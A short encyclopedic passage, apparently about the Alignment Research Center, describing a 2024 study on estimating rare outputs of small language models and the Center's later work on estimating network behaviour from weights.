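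Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested estimates of this general kind in 2024. They estimated how often small language models would produce particular words that were too rare to turn up in random samples. Searching for inputs that led to the word worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than plain sampling. They noted that training a model to lower such an estimate would generalize adversarial training.

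In 2025, the Center narrowed its aim to estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. In January 2026, it published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as test cases that researchers had yet to explain.
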